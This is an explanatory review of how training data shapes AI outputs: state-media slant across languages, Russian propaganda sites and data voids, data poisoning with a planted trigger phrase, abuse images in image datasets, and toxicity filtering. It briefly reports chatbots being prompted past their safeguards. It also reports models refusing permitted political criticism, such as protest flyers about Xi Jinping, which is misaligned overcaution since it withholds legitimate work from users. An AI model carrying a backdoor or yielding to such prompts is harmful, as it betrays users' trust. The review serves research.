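The 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became. The judge only had to say which of two answers was more favourable, so a slightly warmer adjective counted as much as a flat denial of autocracy. The design also probably exaggerated the effect. Llama 2's earlier training data contained hardly any Chinese text that might have counteracted the new articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have the strongest effect. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be spread among trillions of other tokens. The team repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1, but describes the study as evidence for a plausible mechanism,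 not as an imitation of commercial training.

### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, but they can ask either model the same question in Chinese and in English. A model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text. If state-coordinated media has influenced the model, its Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions should be more favourable than its English ones.

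The fourth study tested this prediction first with human judges, following a plan the team had registered in advance. The team put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese answers were not more positive about everything.

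The team then used AI judges for a larger test of 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the Chinese answer won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for its GPT-4o. Asking in Chinese made no consistent difference to answers about Britain and the United States, but it made several models' answers about Russia and North Korea more favorable. This may be because Chinese newspapers write favorably about friendly governments, but the team did not test that explanation.

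Researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, so the fifth study used 822 Chinese requests from real ChatGPT users and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap between languages appeared again in every model. In a sample of Chinese users' political requests, 30% asked for information or an opinion, and half asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, so any slant could end up in people's own writing.

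The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan. In these cases, one country's media is more likely to dominate a model's training data in that language. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than the English ones. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly held when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead.

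### Newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time it came out, so the team repeated several of the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine models in *Model Audit*, on the project's website, gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the paper's authors, also reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. A correlation of −1 would mean that answers became more favourable in exact proportion as press freedom fell.

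A small gap between a model's answers in different languages can mislead, because the model may be equally slanted in every language. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave answers about China that were more favourable in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing models with one another within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both.

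Messing also writes that newer models memorise state media phrases at much higher rates. Some of the increase may come from the method. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The revised scoring accepted a match anywhere in the output, so a longer output had more chances to match. Refusals also complicate the country comparison. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the team dropped every question a model refused in either language, which removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

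### What else could explain the gap?

Waight and colleagues concede that the result of each of their studies could have other explanations, some of them harmless, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results together better than any alternative.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people writing in Chinese tend to be more favourable to China than people writing in English, even when the state hasn't scripted the text. The third study gives this some support, since even ordinary web pages made Llama more favourable. But the state also influences ordinary pages, because censors remove criticism from them. A developer who deleted every scripted article could therefore still have a corpus with too little criticism of the government.

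Post-training could also contribute. Companies may do less of it in some languages, or a model may learn to treat a question in Chinese as coming from someone in China and adjust its answer. Tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, suggest that models learn some local restrictions. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how the board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping but made all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned laws against insulting the king in its reasoning for many of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Caution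 about such laws could make answers more favourable to a government even if the corpus contained no propaganda. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so this caution doesn't affect every model.

Poor translation is a less convincing explanation, because it should also have affected the questions not about China. The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Countries with little press freedom also differ from countries with a free press in wealth, how much their people publish online and how well models handle their languages, and any of these might influence the answers.

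Predicting a model's politics from the community whose language it learned is also risky. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models that other developers had adapted from one base model for different language communities. They asked about ten disputed wartime claims, such as the denial of atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. The models differed in their later training, not their original corpus, so the result doesn't contradict the Llama experiment. But it shows that slant depends on more than which side's language a developer adds.

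The gap between languages has lasted through several generations of models. Nobody outside the companies can yet calculate how much of it comes from scripted news, censorship, ordinary opinion or post-training. Readers also cannot tell from the gap which answer is more accurate, because English answers draw on English-language media, which have their own slant.

### The Pravda network

The Chinese scripts were written for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues think that any influence on AI models has so far been unintentional. The Pravda network looks more deliberate. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. According to the French government agency Viginum, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English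 sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

The most widely quoted figure on the network's success comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear response in 18%. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported that chatbots had supported false claims in only 5% of 416 answers, though the two tests differed in several ways.

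| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subjects | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | 13 questions, including 5 from NewsGuard's report |
| Wording | Neutral, leading, or designed to produce falsehoods | Yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The chatbots linked to Pravda at fairly similar rates in the two tests but endorsed what they found at very different rates, and the wording of the prompts probably explains much of that difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways. One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one tried to make the chatbot write misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The third kind produced 150 of the 450 answers, which could in principle account for almost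 the entire 33% but probably doesn't, because NewsGuard gives examples of failures with milder wording. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (he had not), and four answered yes when asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard did not publish results for each kind of prompt, so nobody else can calculate how much each contributed.

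The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues checked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. Timing may also have mattered, because Alyukov's team ran its test in April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, a search for the Truth Social story could have returned NewsGuard's debunking.

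The 5% figure comes from 416 answers to just 13 questions, each asked 32 times across four chatbots, two locations and four repeats, so a different set of questions could easily give a different result. Requiring chatbots to begin their answers with "yes" or "no" may also make them more careful than in ordinary conversation.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues used their questions to compare two explanations. They reasoned that if the network had groomed the models, links to Pravda should appear in answers to all sorts of questions about the war. The other explanation was a data void, a topic with few reliable sources. For example, someone might ask whether a Russian missile killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. No reputable newspaper has covered the story, even to deny it, so the search engine finds only the sites that invented or copied it, and the chatbot bases its answer on those.

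The results fit the second explanation better. Three of the questions were about well-known claims that journalists had often debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and no answer to those questions linked to Pravda. All 34 answers that did link to Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's questions or to very specific ones that the team had modelled on Pravda stories. Copilot produced 28 of them. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim, although about a third of the rest treated Pravda as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

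The data-void account leaves some of the false answers unexplained. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, and it never linked to Pravda. It may have drawn those answers from other websites or from its training data, or made them up. The account also doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no one else has reason to cover. The team doubts that Pravda works this way, since its sites translate almost everything that pro-Kremlin sources publish.

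Later audits have given very different percentages, largely because they used different questions. The Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on contested subjects. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, while 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and least of all when people ask general questions about Ukraine. It attributes the higher estimates to small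 sets of questions. The risk of getting propaganda in reply is much higher for someone checking an obscure rumour than for someone asking a broad question about the war, who is unlikely to get any.

These audits provide very little evidence about training data, because the chatbots could search the web, and NewsGuard itself wrote that the network was infiltrating their "retrieved data". A company can fix that by excluding the network's sites from its search results. FDD (2026) points out that paywalls add to the problem, because chatbots tend to send users to pages that anyone can open, and state media are usually free to read while many newspapers aren't.

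### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked instead at Common Crawl, a common source of training data. Researchers found 37 articles from the network's English-language site there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by providing a complete list of its pages. But a single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, and most of the 40,000 would probably be filtered out. If they were kept at Dolma 3's average rate, about 500 would reach the final corpus, though news articles might be kept more often.

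The researchers then tested whether a model had absorbed propaganda of this kind. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. They gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

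They could not run the same test on the Pravda network because it published most of its articles after December 2023, when the model's training data ends. Few newer base models of that size are publicly available.

The model did not necessarily memorise a text just because it was in the archive. Common Crawl had also stored nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them too few times to memorise them. Sites in a Chinese operation, Glassbridge, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive holds the pages without the articles. A press release distributed through Glassbridge sites, promoting a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about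 the Iraq War, did load as plain text, and the model could reproduce it.

The evidence doesn't support as much confidence as DFRLab expresses when it concludes that Pravda's pages in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Nobody has yet shown that a model learned anything from those pages, and a model that can reproduce the RT article on request might still call it false when a user asks about the laboratories. Testing whether Pravda's articles change a model's answers would require something like the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, with those articles in place of the Chinese ones.

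### How few documents can change a model?

DFRLab also cites a finding that a few hundred malicious documents can compromise a model. The finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on corpora containing a small number of planted documents. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. About 250 were enough for every model, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison.

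Changing a model's opinion about Ukraine differs from teaching it to respond to an artificial trigger phrase. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so extra clean text doesn't contradict what they teach. Words such as "Crimea" and "Zelensky" appear in an enormous number of other documents, which also affect what the model learns to say next, and a few hundred planted articles would have to compete with them. Opinions therefore probably depend on the share of text on a subject that pushes in one direction. China's state-coordinated media accounts for up to 24% of the documents naming certain leaders or institutions in Chinese CulturaX, and Pravda's English pages almost certainly have a far smaller share.

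An obscure rumour falls between these cases. When Pravda is the only source on an invented theft or a secret laboratory, little in the corpus contradicts the claim, so a model might learn it from relatively few pages. Data voids could therefore cause trouble in training as well as in web search, though none of these experiments tested that.

Anthropic notes that even for triggers, the finding may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a corpus. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. DFRLab may therefore be too pessimistic in warning that only a full retraining can repair a poisoned model.

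At least one developer already filters for state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The paper justifies this partly by citing NewsGuard's finding about chatbots, although that finding mostly concerned web search. The topic filter is still a sensible addition, because a list of banned websites can't catch copies on other sites. In CulturaX, a list covering every government and news site that Waight and colleagues identified could have removed at most about one in eight of the documents containing Chinese state-coordinated text.

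## How does abusive material get into training data, and what does it do to outputs?

Hateful text and images of child sexual abuse get into training data when crawlers collect them from public pages along with everything else and filters fail to remove them. The abuse images are illegal. They are very rare in the datasets researchers have checked, but even one copy harms the person in it. Hateful text is often legal and far more common, and a model trained on it will sometimes produce it without being asked.

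### LAION-5B

The best-documented case concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web images that LAION, a small German non-profit, published in 2022. David Thiel, who investigated the list for the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained how it was made in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). LAION took image addresses from Common Crawl, along with the descriptions that web pages supply for people who can't see the pictures. A model compared each picture with its description and discarded obvious mismatches, such as an ant labelled as a fruit. The dataset held addresses, captions and a few scores, but no pictures, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to download the images from the original websites. Stability AI, which helped fund the dataset, trained its Stable Diffusion image generator on part of it.

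LAION tried to keep illegal images out by using keywords and a model that classified what each picture showed. But in 2021 its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the list.

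Thiel's team began checking in September 2023, after an outsider raised concerns and could not get anyone to act. The researchers could not legally look at the images, so they sent the images' addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares it with known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images, then checked the matches. The team also looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones and ran those through the same process. Thiel (2023) describes these methods in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Some came from mainstream social media and popular adult sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI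 Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) described this as a temporary step taken "in an abundance of caution". It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. The withdrawal did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the images.

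### The cleaned version

Anyone could compare the corrected list with the old version to find the removed links, so LAION also removed tens of millions of others at the same time. LAION (2024) describes the result, Re-LAION-5B, which it released in August 2024 with 5.53 billion image-and-caption pairs. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied several thousand more. LAION had computed fingerprints for its own images in early 2023, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links that matched.

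It also removed about 65 million pairs that its filters marked as suspicious. A stricter edition leaves out 176 million pairs, including most of the explicit images. LAION still advises against using either edition to build commercial products.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says that more than half of those links were probably dead by then. Thiel had guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team found, though by his own account this was a gut feeling. They were counting different things, because LAION's bound covers only images that its partners already knew about and that exactly matched a stored fingerprint. It excludes abuse images that nobody has reported and may miss resized copies. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched anything in LAION's records, which suggests that exact matching missed some of what the Stanford team had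 found. About 30% of the links his team checked no longer worked, so some images that early models learned from had already disappeared.

### Matching against known images

These fingerprints are hashes, like the ones developers use to find duplicate documents, and companies can compare them without storing the images. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of abuse material from technology companies and maintains a list of confirmed images. Its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

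Some systems use exact hashes, which change completely if a single pixel changes. Others, including PhotoDNA, use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses a picture. A perceptual system needs a cut-off for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and a loose cut-off catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Neither method can recognise a new image. Classifiers can help by estimating whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, but someone with legal permission to view the picture needs to check the result.

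Few people have legal permission to handle child sexual abuse images. American researchers may not search for such images or keep them, even to clean a dataset, so they depend on partners. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, and British prosecutors have an agreement with the Internet Watch Foundation. Two researchers at Purdue University got permission by having local police deputise them, and they work in a secure police facility. Companies that want to test whether a finished model can produce abuse images face a similar legal problem. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that no federal law protects them, and that an exemption in Arkansas doesn't shield anyone from federal prosecution.

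Outsiders could check LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel suspects that the closed datasets behind other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees.

### NudeNet and Amazon

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (October 2025) describes nearly 680 images in the collection that the centre knows or suspects show the abuse or exploitation of minors. More than 120 show victims whom the authorities have identified or already know of. The dataset had been available to download since June 2019, and the centre found over 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works the centre read, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. Some of the software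 that developers use to remove explicit pictures was therefore trained on pictures of abuse.

Amazon's case is larger and more confusing. In 2025 the company scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training on them, and sent NCMEC more than a million reports of possible abuse material. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes an NCMEC official who said the reports were useless to investigators because they contained almost nothing about where the files came from. Amazon replied that it didn't have that information and had deliberately set a loose cut-off for flagging files.

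The cut-off was very loose. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that April, Amazon (2026) wrote that its own reviewers had since checked all 1,098,047 detections and confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250. The company withdrew the rest and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed files where it had them.

A loose cut-off makes sense for filtering, since a developer with billions of images loses very little by deleting a million harmless ones. It makes much less sense for reporting, because every false report takes attention from reports about children in danger. The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and journalists and senators took the total for that box as evidence of a large number of AI-made abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports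 concerned an AI-made image.

| Dataset | Size | Abuse images found | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion links | 1,008 confirmed, 3,226 suspected | Outside organisations, chiefly the Canadian centre |
| NudeNet | Over 700,000 images | Nearly 680 known or suspected | The Canadian centre |
| Amazon's 2025 web data | Billions of items | 4,376 confirmed | Amazon |

Roughly one in a thousand images in NudeNet is known or suspected abuse material, compared with one confirmed image for every 5.8 million links in LAION-5B. The searches differed, but a gap that wide probably reflects a difference in what the datasets contain. Collecting nude pictures from adult sites and social media is much more likely to pick up abuse images than collecting pictures of everything.

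Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had also turned up possible abuse images, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data during 2025, excluding Amazon's. That count is hard to reconcile with the NCMEC official's earlier remark that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of reports.

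### Harm to the people in the pictures

These images harm the people in them even if no model ever produces anything similar. Every developer who downloads the pictures that a list such as LAION-5B links to makes another copy of a record of someone's abuse. Many victims have lived with such copying for years. NCMEC describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives.

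Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation told 404 Media that victims now also have to live with knowing that a machine has learned from their abuse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that offenders have added to this harm by using AI to make new images of known victims from old ones. Removing an image from a dataset prevents some further copying, which is reason enough to remove it, whatever the effect on the model.

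### What an image model can combine

It is less clear how much abuse images add to what a model can do. Image generators can combine things they learned separately. For example, a model trained on separate pictures of astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, and Thiel thinks this was enough for them to produce abuse images. His report says that the abuse images in LAION-5B probably have some further influence, though not necessarily a drastic one. He worries most about images that appear repeatedly, because a model may learn to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

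Research on harmless pictures supports that worry. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Only a tiny fraction of the results, 109 pictures, were near copies of training images, but they show that a model can reproduce an image almost exactly if its training data contains enough copies.

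If models produce abuse images mainly by combining what they learned from explicit material and from pictures of children, a developer who deletes every known abuse image will still have a model that can produce new ones. Even removing either explicit material or pictures of children from the corpus may not prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a harmless test. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training images of one concept, such as children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

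Stability AI tried this remedy in 2022, saying it had filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Some users complained of censorship, and the version was much less popular than the ones before and after it. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) cites researchers who found that a later Stability model produced a higher proportion of explicit pictures. The filter may explain the difference, but so may users' choice of model, since people who wanted explicit pictures had good reason to avoid version 2.

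### Hateful text

A language model learns to predict the next token, so the probability it gives an insult roughly matches how often insults appear in similar contexts in its training data.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentence openings from OpenWebText, the public imitation of OpenAI's WebText, and had several models continue them. They counted a continuation as toxic if Google's Perspective API scored it 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of a non-toxic opening, at least one was toxic 48% of the time. For toxic openings, the figure was 88%.

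The 48% figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening is toxic, so the rate for a single continuation is much lower. It would be about 2.6% if every harmless opening carried the same risk, and higher on average if a few openings produced most of the toxic text. The researchers also scored the training data, and found that 2.1% of OpenWebText documents and 4.3% of a sample from WebText were toxic. A score for a whole document isn't comparable with a score for one sentence, but the figures are of the same order of magnitude, as one would expect from a model that imitates its training data.

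The team also had the models write without a prompt. Within 100 attempts, each of the five models typically produced at least one text that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Because they had no prompt, the toxicity must have come from what the models had learned.

Later measurements show a wide gap between base models and finished chatbots. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, classified about 0.2% of the English documents they sampled from Meta's pretraining corpus as probably toxic. They then tested the models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, many subtly hostile. Between 21% and 26% of the base models' outputs were toxic, compared with at most 0.02% for the chat versions. Each chat version had the same pretraining as its base model, so post-training must account for the difference. The base models' rate is roughly a hundred times the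 toxic share of the corpus, mainly because the test puts a model in contexts where hateful text is common.

Post-training works unevenly across languages. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 models in 17 languages and found more toxic output in languages with less available text. It also found that larger models tended to be more toxic, and that post-training reduced toxicity but didn't eliminate it.

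### Do larger image datasets contain more hate?

A bigger dataset can contain a higher share of abusive material, even though developers sometimes hope that size will dilute it. *Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the captions in two LAION datasets, one with 400 million image-caption pairs and one with about 2 billion. It used a classifier to find captions that were hateful, aggressive or aimed at particular people. The share of such captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset, a relative increase in a small percentage. Removing images that looked explicit did not remove all the hateful captions, because an ordinary photograph can have a racist description.

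*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 models that match pictures with labels, all trained on the same two datasets. The researchers gave the models portraits of people from different ethnic groups. Training on the bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling a Black man "criminal" by 65% among the larger models, but lowered it by 20% among the smaller ones. It also made the models less likely to label people as apes. More hateful captions therefore did not consistently lead to more hateful labels, and the two datasets differed in many other ways that could have affected the results.

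### Data or prompt?

A harmful output always depends on the training data to some degree, since a model can't use a slur it has never encountered. But the user's request, the company's instructions and any uploaded picture can matter more. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts for several hours. xAI blamed a change to the instructions sent with each request, which had encouraged Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and fixed the problem without retraining the model.

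Two lawsuits from 2026 raise the same question about images. In the one Michigan Public describes, five women and girls allege that men they knew used tools from xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI) and Stability AI to turn photographs of them as minors into abuse images. One stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images and videos from a single photograph. Because the photograph supplied the victim's likeness, it is impossible to tell from these outputs whether her picture was in the training data.

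In the other suit, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on real abuse images, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. They base this partly on xAI's terms, which allow it to train on anything posted to X. The lead plaintiff also alleges that Grok has generated images of her. If it has, the cause could be training or a user uploading an old picture of her. Finding the picture in xAI's corpus would show that Grok had been exposed to it. Showing that it influenced an output would take more evidence, such as a near copy generated when nobody had uploaded anything, and American law leaves outside researchers almost no way to look for one.

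## Does removing harmful text make a model safer, and what is lost?

The surest way to find out what a kind of text does to a model is to train one model with it and another without it, then give both the same tests. This is expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a computing contract of $476,000 for a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are among the largest in this research. Most of the others have fewer than 2 billion.

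The results depend on what the developer removes. A model trained without text on a specialist subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, is much worse at answering questions about that subject but loses little general ability. Removing abusive language makes a model less abusive at first, but it also makes the model worse at detecting abuse and can make it harder to correct later.

### Less toxic, but worse at spotting toxicity

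For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. For the toxicity tests, they scored each document with Google's Perspective API, removed those above a cut-off and trained a model on the rest. The table shows the results for a version of C4 without its usual banned-word filter. The last three columns give the change relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

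| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output. It also made the model worse at recognising toxic text, even though the team trained every model further on labelled examples before testing it. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. On DynaHate's fourth round the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A filtered model may therefore catch obvious abuse but miss the disguised abuse that moderators most need help finding.

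Question answering also suffered a little. The strictest filter discarded 39% of the text, and having less to learn from may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because discarding the least toxic 8% improved the results. Toxic and useful text overlap. In the other corpus, the Pile, books scored above average for both quality and profanity. A quality filter improved question answering but made the models' output more toxic.

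The halving of toxic output is probably slightly overstated, since Perspective both chose the documents to remove and scored the models' output. Filtering with a word list removed slightly less text than the classifier's 0.5 cut-off and harmed recognition as much, but reduced toxic output by only 25.6%.

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to pretrain models so that they can recognize toxic text, and to deal with toxic output afterwards. That advice is sound only if a model that has learned from a lot of abusive text can still learn not to produce it.

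### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training versions of Olmo-1B, a much smaller and older relative of Olmo 3. They used about 20 billion tokens of C4 as clean text in every version and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. 4chan's share of the corpus ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

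As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 20%, the models' output became more toxic. But after the team tried to correct the models, those trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none. The table shows toxicity scores on ToxiGen, from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
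| Post-training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Post-training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. The team found the 30 components whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted that activity away from the toxic pattern at every step.

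The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. Concepts such as toxicity or formality correspond roughly to directions in that space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts *j*, where each v is the arrow of length one in that concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

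If a model's internal representations of toxicity and informal speech overlap, steering it away from toxicity will also make it stuffy, and steering it hard will damage its writing generally. Training on a corpus with plenty of toxic examples tends to give toxicity a more separate direction in those representations, so steering can reduce it with less effect on the model's other behavior.

The researchers measured entanglement directly only in a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. As they added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement of those patterns fell sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8. They tested the Olmo models indirectly, by training simple classifiers to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with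 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, and more of them were highly accurate. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

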